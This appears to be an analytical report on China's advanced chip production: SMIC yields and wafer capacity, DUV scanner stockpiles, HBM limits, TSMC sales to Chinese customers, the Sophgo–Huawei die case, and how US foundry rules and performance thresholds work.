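| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield at 0.14 | Good dies | Yield at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 140 mm² | 448 | 82% | 369 | 91% |
| Ascend 950 (one of two) | 400 mm² | 143 | 57% | 82 | 76% |
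| Ascend 910C (one of two) | 665 mm² | 80 | 39% | 32 | 63% |

These estimates come from a crude model that treats every defect as fatal, though designers often include spare circuits. It also assumes that N+3 has no more defects per unit area than SMIC's older processes, which is optimistic for a new process. Still, the model helps explain why Huawei shrank its accelerator dies, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. A wafer of 910C dies supplies about 16 accelerators and a wafer of 950 dies about 41, though each 950 contains 40% less logic silicon.

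In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), TechInsights judged that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre accelerators, because their dies are much larger than a phone chip's and would have poor yields. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+3 for both the Ascend 950 and its successor. TechInsights' objection is strongest for dies near the 910C's size, which Huawei has moved away from.

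### How good are the yield estimates?

SMIC doesn't publish yields, and the outside figures for its AI chips run from 20% to 40%.

The lowest yield estimate comes from CSIS, a Washington think tank, which put the yield of fully functional 7 nm chips at 20%, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Wccftech also reported that the bank Mizuho estimated about 30% for 2025. Morgan Stanley forecast 30% for the end of that year, though Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relied on a snippet of the bank's report posted on social media. The highest figure comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in February 2025, citing industry sources, that the 910C had reached nearly 40% and that Huawei was aiming for 60%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.

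Some yield estimates count a chip as a failure if it works but misses its target speed or voltage. By this stricter measure, four in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, reportedly fail, though Tom's Hardware points out that Cambricon could sell some of them as slower products. CSIS's "fully functional" standard is probably strict as well, so it may exclude chips with a few dead cores that Huawei could still sell.

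A reasonable working range for the yield of a large die is 30–40%. Nobody outside the companies has published evidence that SMIC reached Huawei's 60% target.

### How many advanced wafers

Estimates of capacity differ even more than those of yield. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources, who in February 2026 put China's output of 7 nm-class and more advanced chips below 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years.

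The two figures may differ partly because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, meaning what the installed lines could process, while Nikkei reported output, which can be lower because lines may stand partly idle while engineers tune them or wait for a missing machine. Nikkei's number is also more recent than the SemiAnalysis forecast, so it is the safer guide to what Chinese factories were producing in early 2026, while the 100,000 figure is a target rather than actual output.

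SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company working on advanced chips. Pengxinwei, a Shenzhen company that the House Select Committee on the CCP counts as part of Huawei's network of fabs, concentrates on advanced logic chips. Shenzhen's state investment arm owns Pengxinwei, two other fabs in the network and the toolmaker SiCarrier. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest chipmaker, because the government told it to. Hua Hong expects to make several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

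Some of these factories could buy equipment that SMIC's advanced lines could not. CSIS's sources said that SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei fab in Dongguan legally bought the etching, deposition and inspection machines that SMIC needed. SiEn and Pensun had told their American suppliers that they would use the machines only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. BIS put both companies on the Entity List in December 2024.

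### The stock of DUV machines

Chinese companies have bought many of the scanners a factory needs to add advanced capacity. The Economist cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The estimate probably comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington group. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* examines the CTS count, which found that Chinese logic and memory makers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, excluding foreign-owned fabs in China. About 270 are NXT:1980i machines and 28 are newer, more precise models.

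According to CTS, Chinese firms bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. If so, they had at most about 164 immersion scanners at the end of 2023, which agrees with The Economist's "more than double". Tom's Hardware cautions that nobody can reconstruct these purchases from ASML's accounts. Data that the House committee obtained from ASML provide a partial check. They show that China took 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, or about 90 of the 129 sold. CTS may have derived its 2024 number from the same data, in which case the two sources are not independent.

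The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives a smaller number in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, about 180 DUV machines imported from 2021 to 2024. This covers only four years and leaves out the large purchases of 2025, so it does not contradict CTS.

Chinese purchases of lithography machines have closely tracked the controls. From January to July 2023, with Dutch licensing due to begin in September, China's imports of Dutch lithography machines rose 64.8% on the year before to $2.58 billion. Shen (2023) reported that these imports had already passed ASML's full-year forecast for its sales to China. After the Dutch government restricted the newer models, Chinese orders for them fell to zero, and orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Chinese buyers continued to receive that model in 2025, when it too needed a Dutch licence,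 because the Dutch government could still approve individual sales.

The buying rush seems to have ended in 2026. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 14% in the second quarter of 2026, presumably in part because customers had bought ahead. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have enough DUV machines for about three years of expansion, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by the Russian site iXBT in *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (2026). They bought from ASML rather than wait for the few scanners that Chinese companies have begun to build.

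A count of scanners overstates what China can do at 7 nm. Many of these machines serve memory plants or 28 nm lines, and it is unclear how many work. They also depend on foreign spare parts and servicing. But CTS argues that their owners could reassign them. It estimates that one NXT:1980i could support production of more than 100,000 910C-class accelerators a year if the factory had all the other equipment it needed, according to iXBT's *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026).

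At 33 good dies a wafer, making 100,000 two-die accelerators a year takes about 6,000 wafers, or 500 a month. At one scanner per 500 wafers a month, SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000 wafers a month would occupy about 90 scanners, a third of the NXT:1980i stock. A shortage of lithography machines is therefore unlikely to have kept SMIC below 20,000 wafers a month. A shortage of etching, deposition and inspection machines is a more likely cause, since quadruple patterning uses many of them and American suppliers dominate those markets. Low yields and slow learning may matter as much.

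### Memory, the tighter limit

China also makes far less HBM than its logic factories could use. Manufacturers make HBM by thinning ordinary DRAM dies, drilling vertical connections through them and stacking eight or more. Every join has to work, so if each of eight joins succeeded 95% of the time, for example, only 66% of the stacks would be good. Each bad stack wastes several finished memory dies.

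CXMT is the main Chinese producer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its ordinary memory is competitive enough for Huawei to use in some of its most expensive Kirin 9030 phones, Ahmad and Wagner found, though the process is roughly one generation behind that of the Samsung memory in others. CXMT's HBM is newer and scarcer. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the best foreign products. For production, Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. XMC, a smaller Chinese firm, makes perhaps a tenth as much HBM.

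It takes about five months to turn a memory wafer into a finished accelerator, so most of the 2026 increase in memory production will show up in accelerator output in 2027. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for about 240,000 Ascend accelerators in 2026. Each accelerator has two logic dies, so at 82 good dies per wafer, all of them would need fewer than 6,000 logic wafers that year. Even at CSIS's 20% yield, they would need about 17,000, which is less than one month's output at the upper end of Nikkei's figure. The disagreement over whether SMIC can process 20,000 or 45,000 advanced wafers a month therefore matters little for accelerators that depend on Chinese HBM in 2026.

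Huawei has got round the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in two ways. First, it has been using up foreign HBM. Chinese firms had collected more than 10 million stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Second, Huawei has designed a version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, that apparently does without HBM. Epoch AI infers from the specifications and a purported photograph that it uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones. The 950PR's memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the version with HBM. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing prompts, which needs a lot of calculation but relatively little data transfer to and from memory.

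The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should ease as CXMT expands. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 the low performance of each Huawei chip will begin to matter more than the HBM shortage. That performance depends partly on how much more SMIC can get out of its DUV machines.

### How much further DUV can go

Analysts disagree about whether SMIC can move to smaller nodes. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told The Economist that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks that China cannot effectively pursue nodes below 7 nm without EUV. But the House Select Committee on the CCP thinks that the newest immersion scanners, of which China has a few, can make chips at 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm, though probably with poor yields.

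Ahmad and Wagner outline a possible successor to N+3, which they call N+4. It could run four of the lowest wires through each row of transistors instead of five, shortening the row from 228 to 198 nm. With gates slightly closer together, density would rise by about a fifth, to 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's N5. But the third wiring layer would have to shrink from 40 to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning. The second would probably need quadruple patterning too, unless SMIC gave up some freedom in how it routes the wires. Ahmad and Wagner find each change plausible on its own, but they expect that together the changes would make N+4 slower to develop, more expensive and easier to get wrong than N+3.

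A later N+5 could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which would free space on the front and raise density to about 164 million. SMIC would have to thin each wafer and align a new set of contacts from behind, which it has shown no sign of doing in production.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Nobody has found an N+4 chip in a product, so Dai's judgement fits the evidence so far. Ahmad and Wagner project what SMIC could do if it accepted the cost, and with state backing and captive customers, it may accept costs that TSMC would not. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for an accelerator due in late 2028. By then TSMC should be producing at 1.6 nm, with roughly twice the density.

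In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies. Its LogicFolding technique splits one block of circuitry across two or more dies and bonds them face to face, which shortens the wires between transistors. Huawei says this will give it density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. That figure includes the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. When Ahmad and Wagner counted transistors the same way for an AMD accelerator made with TSMC's 2026 processes, they got 460 million per square millimetre, against Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with stacked logic in 2030. Each stacked chip will use at least two layers of advanced silicon instead of one, so Huawei will need more wafers from SMIC to make the same number of chips.

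## How far Chinese designers turned to foreign foundries

If the tool controls sent Chinese orders abroad, foreign foundries should have sold more to Chinese designers after October 2022 than they otherwise would have. TSMC's published figures are the closest available test of this. Its sales to Chinese customers other than Huawei rose after the controls, but they had risen much faster in the two years before.

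### TSMC's sales to Chinese customers

TSMC assigns its revenue to regions mainly by where each customer has its headquarters. In 2020, Chinese customers brought in NT$233.78 billion, or 17.45% of sales, according to the Taipei Times. Their share fell to 9% in 2025, but TSMC's total sales almost tripled, so its sales to Chinese customers still grew by nearly half.

Huawei's orders ended in September 2020, which further distorts the comparison. For 2019 and 2020, the right-hand column excludes TSMC's second-largest customer, presumably Huawei.

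| Year | TSMC revenue (NT$ bn) | Chinese share | Chinese customers (NT$ bn) | Without presumed Huawei orders (NT$ bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,070 | 20% | 214 | 61 |
| 2020 | 1,339 | 17% | 234 | 66 |
| 2021 | 1,587 | 10% | 159 | 159 |
| 2022 | 2,264 | 11% | 249 | 249 |
| 2023 | 2,162 | 12% | 259 | 259 |
| 2024 | 2,894 | 11% | 318 | 318 |
| 2025 | 3,809 | 9% | 343 | 343 |

Except for 2020, the amounts for Chinese customers are TSMC's total multiplied by their share, which TSMC rounds to a whole percentage point. Because of this rounding, the 2025 amount could be about NT$19 billion too high or too low.

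Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese customers other than Huawei nearly quadrupled their spending at TSMC, while the rest of the company's sales roughly doubled. The US issued the tool controls in the last quarter of 2022, too late to explain the rise. The chip shortage of 2021, when foundries everywhere filled up, probably explains some of it. From 2022 to 2025, Chinese spending rose another 38%, while TSMC's total sales rose 68%.

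The fall in China's share of TSMC's revenue since 2024 is also weak evidence that Chinese designers left. If they had spent the same amount in 2025 as in 2024, their share would have dropped to 8.4%, because customers elsewhere were buying so much more. By TSMC's regional percentages, North American customers accounted for about NT$830 billion of the NT$915 billion in revenue that the company added in 2025. Sales to China grew by around 8%, which was in the middle of the range for regions without a customer like Nvidia. Sales grew by 18% in the rest of Asia outside Japan and 5% in Japan, and fell slightly in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

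Quarterly sales to Chinese customers were similarly flat in money terms. Chinese customers' share of sales was 9% in the last quarter of 2024, which means it was somewhere between 11% and 13% in the first nine months, but sales to them work out at about NT$80 billion a quarter in both periods. They were about NT$79 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and NT$94 billion in the fourth.

AI chips have since raised TSMC's total revenue again. It reached NT$1.49 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, supplied 68% of that revenue, up from 57% a year earlier, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). If Chinese customers were still spending NT$80–95 billion a quarter, their share would have been only 5–6%. News reports could therefore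 describe TSMC's Chinese business as shrinking in a year when no Chinese designer cancelled an order.

### What billing by headquarters hides

TSMC's Chinese revenue share covers only chips that Chinese companies order themselves, so it understates how much Chinese buyers depend on TSMC. If Nvidia designs an accelerator in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan and a Chinese internet company buys it, TSMC's revenue from the chip counts as North American. The same is true of a Qualcomm processor in a Xiaomi phone.

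It also doesn't show where TSMC makes the chips. The company's factories in Nanjing and Shanghai, which mainly make 16 nm and 28 nm chips, earned about NT$39.2 billion in net profit in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026). Some of that profit may come from foreign customers, and TSMC counts sales to them in their home regions.

Orders through intermediaries can hide a Chinese designer altogether. If a design-services firm in Taiwan places the order, the revenue may count as Taiwanese. How often this happens is unknown, but TSMC's guidance of November 2026 calls for closer checks on orders from overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

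TSMC publishes revenue by region and by node but not the two together, which is the largest gap in the data for testing the claim about tool controls. In 2025, nodes of 28 nm and older brought in about 19% of TSMC's wafer revenue, while Chinese customers accounted for 9% of its sales. If those customers had bought nothing newer than 28 nm, they would have provided nearly half of TSMC's mature-node revenue. That seems unlikely, given how many automotive suppliers and industrial chipmakers in other countries use those nodes, so Chinese designers were probably buying a good deal of advanced silicon.

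This is hard to reconcile with The Daily Upside's *TSMC Shrugs Off Shrinking Chinese Market Share* (2025), which claims that US restrictions had "effectively blocked" TSMC from selling advanced chips to China all year. The restrictions in force in 2025 applied mainly to AI chips and to companies on US export-control lists. A Chinese designer of phone processors could still order chips made at the newest nodes.

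Samsung does not publish its foundry revenue by region. In the second quarter of 2026, its foundry revenue was less than a twelfth of TSMC's, so its Chinese orders could match TSMC's only if they made up most of its foundry business. Samsung matters here because of particular customers, chiefly Baidu.

### Mature nodes

For chips at 28 nm and older, the tool controls should if anything shift orders to Chinese foundries. BIS still allowed sales of most equipment for these nodes, and a Chinese foundry that cannot easily expand at 7 nm can spend its money on 28 nm lines instead. Beijing also encourages Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which should add to the shift.

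SMIC's accounts fit this expectation. Its revenue from Chinese customers rose from roughly $5.4 billion in 2022 to roughly $6.8 billion in 2024, or from about 74% to about 85% of its total revenue. The share rose partly because sales to foreign customers fell by about a third, so the increase in share overstates how far Chinese orders moved to SMIC. SMIC's factories ran at about 75% of capacity in 2023 and above 90% in 2025, even though the company kept adding lines.

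More recent evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. SMIC's net profit for the third quarter of 2026 was 123.4% higher than a year before, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026), which credits growing Chinese demand. But higher prices can also raise profit, and the newspaper had a reason to choose a good quarter because its editorial argues that US controls have failed.

Chinese foundries seem so far to have taken most of the growth in Chinese demand for older chips, while TSMC kept much of the business it had. Nodes of 28 nm and older fell from about 23% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2024 to 19% in 2025, but since the company grew by 32%, sales at those nodes probably rose by around 9%. TSMC told shareholders that new capacity, especially in China, will challenge foundries elsewhere, including TSMC.

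Foreign foundries remain very large suppliers to China. TSMC earned about $11 billion from Chinese companies in 2025, 9 per cent of its revenue, while SMIC, China's largest foundry, earned a little over $9 billion from all its customers. The gap probably comes from advanced nodes.

### Chinese designs made abroad

Foundries rarely discuss their customers, and Chinese designers have grown more discreet since 2022, so the evidence for individual orders varies in strength. A company often announces the node of a new chip without naming the foundry. The node usually limits the possibilities to TSMC and Samsung, but identifying which one made the chip still depends on press reports or a teardown.

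| Design | Foundry and node | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Kunlun, first generation (2019) | Samsung, 14 nm | Documented: both companies announced it |
| Alibaba Hanguang 800 accelerator (2019) | TSMC, 12 nm | Alibaba announced the node; the foundry is reported |
| Alibaba Yitian 710 server processor (2021) | TSMC, 5 nm | Alibaba announced the node; the foundry is reported |
| Biren BR100 accelerator (2022) | TSMC, 7 nm | Biren announced the node; the foundry is reported |
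| ByteDance accelerator, designed with Broadcom | TSMC, 5 nm | Reported only, from unnamed sources in 2024 |
| Xiaomi XRING O1 phone processor (2025) | TSMC, 3 nm | Xiaomi announced the node; the foundry is reported |

Baidu and Alibaba placed their first orders with foreign foundries three years before the US controls on chipmaking equipment. SMIC was only starting to produce at 14 nm in 2019, so going abroad was the obvious choice for a company that wanted a competitive AI chip. Samsung also packaged Baidu's first Kunlun chip with high-bandwidth memory, which no Chinese company could supply at the time.

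Xiaomi's processor came well after the controls, but it too is weak evidence of their effect. No Chinese foundry offers anything near 3 nm, and SMIC would probably not have offered it in 2025 even if it could have bought American etching and deposition machines freely. However, the Dutch government was withholding EUV machines from China years before October 2022. If that embargo counts as a tool control, one can reasonably argue that it kept SMIC from a 5 nm process and so kept designers like Xiaomi reliant on Taiwanese foundries. In that case, the relevant controls date from about 2019, and the October 2022 rules added little to the effect at the newest nodes.

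Several Chinese AI chip designers responded to the US chip controls by reducing their chips' performance. In November 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and Biren were lowering the processing speed of their most advanced designs so that TSMC could keep making them. In 2024 Reuters reported that two smaller companies, MetaX and Enflame, had submitted less powerful designs to TSMC for the same reason. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the companies have not published their original and revised designs.

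A designer that weakens its chip to stay at TSMC must think either that the weaker chip is a better deal than a full-strength version from SMIC or that SMIC has no spare capacity. SMIC's 7 nm process was available from 2022, but at the defect densities used earlier in this report, a wafer of the largest accelerator dies yields about 50 good dies at TSMC and 32 at SMIC. A designer would have had to pay for over 50% more wafers at SMIC to get the same number of good dies. That alone could justify staying at TSMC, even if SMIC had plenty of spare capacity.

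China's advanced production lines were probably not idle. Nikkei's sources put Chinese output at 7 nm and below under 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, or less than 240,000 a year, and Huawei's phones need much of it. For example, 40 million processors the size of the Kirin 9030 would take about 108,000 wafers at 369 good dies per wafer. SemiAnalysis is much more optimistic and argued in 2025 that SMIC could make several million Ascend dies a year with only a modest part of its capacity. Even on those figures, Huawei gets capacity before other designers. No designer has publicly said that it was refused capacity.

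US rules also pushed some designers back to Chinese foundries, whether or not SMIC had spare capacity. In October 2023 BIS put Biren and Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, on the Entity List with terms that stop foreign foundries from making their chips without a licence. By August 2025 a Chinese company was making a new AI chip for Alibaba, which BIS had not listed, according to The Daily Upside, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

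A source with direct knowledge told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November 2026, when new US rules led TSMC to halt many of their orders. Reuters did not name the designers and could not verify how they had arranged the manufacturing.

### Sophgo, Huawei and the TSMC dies

The largest known order for Chinese AI chips at a foreign foundry was illegal, if the US government's account is right. TSMC made Huawei's first AI accelerator, the Ascend 910, but Huawei could not use TSMC after September 2020 and needed another manufacturer for the successor, the 910B. Analysts generally assumed that SMIC made the 910B.

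In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, which draws on Reuters. The die matched a chip that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC suspended its shipments to Sophgo. Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had once produced, and that Sophgo denied any link with Huawei.

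The teardown established that Huawei used TSMC dies. How they got from Sophgo's order into Huawei's product is less clear. The usual reading is that Sophgo ordered them on Huawei's behalf from the start, and the design is so close to Huawei's own that an innocent explanation is difficult. But the public evidence doesn't establish who paid for the wafers or how many companies took part. CSIS refers to "shell companies", while the reports on TSMC's halt name only Sophgo.

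#### How many dies?

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B logic dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis estimated over 2.9 million, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, and the researcher Lennart Heim estimated about 3 million, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. These numbers are compatible, since the officials gave a minimum, but none comes from a published shipping record.

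Several reports confuse dies with finished chips. Notebookcheck, for instance, writes of dies for nearly three million Ascend chips, which would be right for the 910B, with its one logic die, but the 910C uses two. Two million dies make at most a million 910Cs. CSIS, as reported by Wccftech, estimates about 750,000, which assumes that roughly a quarter are lost. At the same loss rate, 2.9 million dies would make about 1.1 million 910Cs.

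At 50 good dies a wafer, an order of 2 to 2.9 million dies takes 40,000 to 58,000 wafers, compared with the equivalent of 12.9 million wafers that TSMC shipped in 2024. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, the order was worth $400–580 million, or around 5% of TSMC's sales to Chinese customers that year and about 0.5% of all its sales. This was the most important Chinese AI order of the period, but it was too small to show up in the revenue figures in the table above, and its end does not explain the drop in the Chinese share at the end of 2024.

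#### Enforcement

BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. TSMC had more at stake, because US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. In April 2025 Reuters reported, from unnamed sources, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Based on the rough order value above, the largest fine allowed would be $0.8–1.2 billion, so the reported sum looks like an estimate of the legal maximum. Any fine could be lower, since TSMC had reported the match to Washington itself, which regulators normally treat as a reason for leniency.

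#### What the stock did for Huawei

The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. If each contained two dies, they would need about 2.6 million dies in total. Before packaging losses, a stock of 2.9 million dies could therefore have supplied both years' output without any from SMIC. The 2 million dies in CSIS's account would have covered about three-quarters of it.

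Huawei also used SMIC dies, so TSMC's actual share was lower. But because both the 910B and the 910C contained TSMC dies, the apparent growth in Chinese accelerator production from 2024 to 2025 mostly reflects Huawei's use of stockpiled dies.

Replacing those 2.9 million dies at home would have taken about 91,000 SMIC wafers, at 32 good dies per wafer. That is four and a half months of China's total capacity at 7 nm and below in early 2026, using the upper end of Nikkei's estimate. Huawei would have had to make fewer phones, fewer accelerators or both.

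Besides the 2 million dies, Huawei had stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for more than a year of production, according to CSIS's sources cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Once both stocks run down, Huawei has to rely on SMIC for logic and on CXMT for memory.

### What caused the demand

The Sophgo case is the best evidence that a shortage at home pushed orders abroad. SMIC was willing to make Huawei's chips and had a working 7 nm process, yet someone still went to considerable trouble and legal risk to get Huawei's dies from TSMC. Presumably SMIC could not make enough of them, or could not make them cheaply enough. American machines would have helped it make more.

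Huawei wanted TSMC's chips long before the tool controls, and a disguised order would have been attractive in 2024 even if SMIC had been able to buy any American machine. TSMC had better yields, and it had spare capacity at 7 nm because its leading customers had moved on to 5 nm and 3 nm. Huawei had to disguise the order because of the 2020 rule against it, which is separate from the tool controls. The tool controls probably made the TSMC dies more valuable to Huawei, but how much more depends on how quickly SMIC would have expanded without them, which nobody can observe.

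For other designers, the timing of orders is only limited evidence of the equipment controls' effect, because the October 2022 rule restricted chipmaking machines and also cut China off from Nvidia's best accelerators. A Chinese internet company that could no longer buy those accelerators had a new reason to design its own and order them from TSMC, and it would have had that reason even if SMIC had faced no limits on buying equipment. The AI boom began within weeks, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies around the world ordered more AI chips.

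One way to separate these causes is to look at phone, car and networking chips. SMIC could in principle make these chips at 16 nm to 7 nm, and the chip controls mostly don't cover them. If scarce equipment at home was sending designers abroad, Chinese orders for these chips at TSMC should have grown faster than similar orders from, say, Taiwanese or Japanese designers. The effect should also have come late, since a machine that SMIC fails to receive in 2023 reduces its output only a year or more later. Chip controls and the AI boom should not produce this pattern outside AI.

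TSMC must have the numbers for that comparison, as it knows the customer and node for every wafer, but it does not publish the two together. The regional totals it publishes are some evidence against a large effect. After 2022, its revenue from China grew more slowly than its total revenue, and from 2024 to 2025 it also grew more slowly than revenue from the rest of Asia outside Japan. Rounding could easily mask a small effect, as could US rules that were blocking Chinese AI orders at the same time.

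Direct evidence would also include a designer moving a chip with a working SMIC version to TSMC or Samsung because SMIC had no wafers to offer, or SMIC raising its 7 nm prices while finished factory space sat unused for lack of American etching machines. The published cases mostly point the other way. Biren and Moore Threads lost access to foreign foundries, and Alibaba had a chip made in China while the tool controls were in force.

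On this evidence, the tool controls kept some Chinese designers from having a good alternative to TSMC. The evidence doesn't show that the controls drove designers to TSMC, since most had started out at TSMC or Samsung and would have had reasons to stay. Orders placed after 19 November 2026 can't improve the test much, because a Chinese designer's access to an advanced foreign process now depends first on whether it can get a US licence.

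## Which chips a foreign foundry may make for Chinese customers

TSMC and Samsung need the US government's permission to make certain chips for Chinese designers, even when the factory, the designer and the buyer are all outside the United States. Since 2020, BIS has extended this requirement in steps, from orders by Huawei alone to all chips above set levels of computing power, whoever ordered them. Since January 2025 foundries have had to treat almost any advanced logic chip as a controlled AI chip unless someone shows that it isn't, and since 19 November 2026 designers in China have had almost no way to do so.

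### Why US law applies in Taiwan and South Korea

The US limits which chips foreign foundries may make for Chinese customers through the foreign direct product rule, which BIS also uses for chipmaking machines built abroad. Under this rule, a chip can fall under US law even if it contains no American parts. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), this can happen if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component is the direct product of such technology.

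Every advanced fab meets the second test, since BIS takes the view that nobody can produce advanced-node chips without US technology, software and tools.

A chip that meets the test needs a licence only if it also meets a condition about the buyer, the chip or the destination. Without that condition, every phone processor made in Taiwan would need a licence. Each version of the rule sets its own condition, and most of BIS's changes since 2020 have been to that condition.

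BIS cannot inspect a factory in Hsinchu as it can one in Texas, but it has authority over the American companies that supply and service the Hsinchu factory's machines. If a foundry ignored the rule, BIS could put it on the Entity List and cut off its spare parts, software and repairs. TSMC also earns most of its revenue from North American customers, so it has little reason to test how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

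### The Huawei rule of 2020

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept making chips for Huawei. The chips were made in Taiwan and contained too little American content to meet the ordinary 25% threshold for US export controls. In May 2020 BIS responded by applying the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei and its affiliates had designed.

The rule at first covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy finished chips designed by other companies, such as phone processors from Taiwan's MediaTek. In August 2020 BIS dropped that condition and extended the rule to any chip made with the listed US technology or equipment if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September, when the grace period ended.

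The Huawei rule depends on the customer and sets no minimum performance. A foundry can apply it easily if it knows whose chip it is making. If it doesn't know, its chips can end up with Huawei, as when dies that TSMC made for Sophgo turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B.

### Performance limits and how to calculate them

In October 2022 BIS added a licence requirement for exporting chips above a set performance to China, and the foreign direct product rule extended it to chips made abroad. The requirement covered only chips that had high processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the data connection on its best accelerators without reducing their processing power, and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800.

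BIS later wrote that chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as restricted chips. In October 2023 it replaced the limits, using two measures in place of the test of connection speed.

The first measure is total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains it as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the numbers involved. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and neural networks consist largely of such operations. If $M$ is the rate in trillions per second and $b$ is the bit length, then

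$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

Nvidia's H100 accelerator performs about 494.75 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times 494.75 \times 16 = 15{,}832$$

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only dies made with non-planar transistors. The H100's die measures 814 mm², which gives

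$$\text{PD} = \frac{15{,}832}{814} \approx 19.4$$

BIS needed the density measure because a buyer can link many small processors to do the work of a large one. A limit on TPP alone would let through any number of small, efficient chips. The 2023 limits have two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
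| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H100 is at more than three times the upper limit on both measures. A chip of its size would need about 85% less processing power to fall outside the table entirely. Nvidia made roughly that cut with the H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. The exemption kept phone, car and television chips out of the controls, and it became important again in November 2026.

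### Why BIS stopped relying on designers' word

TPP is easy to calculate for an accelerator with a published data sheet, but a foundry making a customer's chip has only the data sheet the customer supplies. On its own, the foundry knows the node and the die size, but not how fast the finished processor will run or how much of the die is used for arithmetic.

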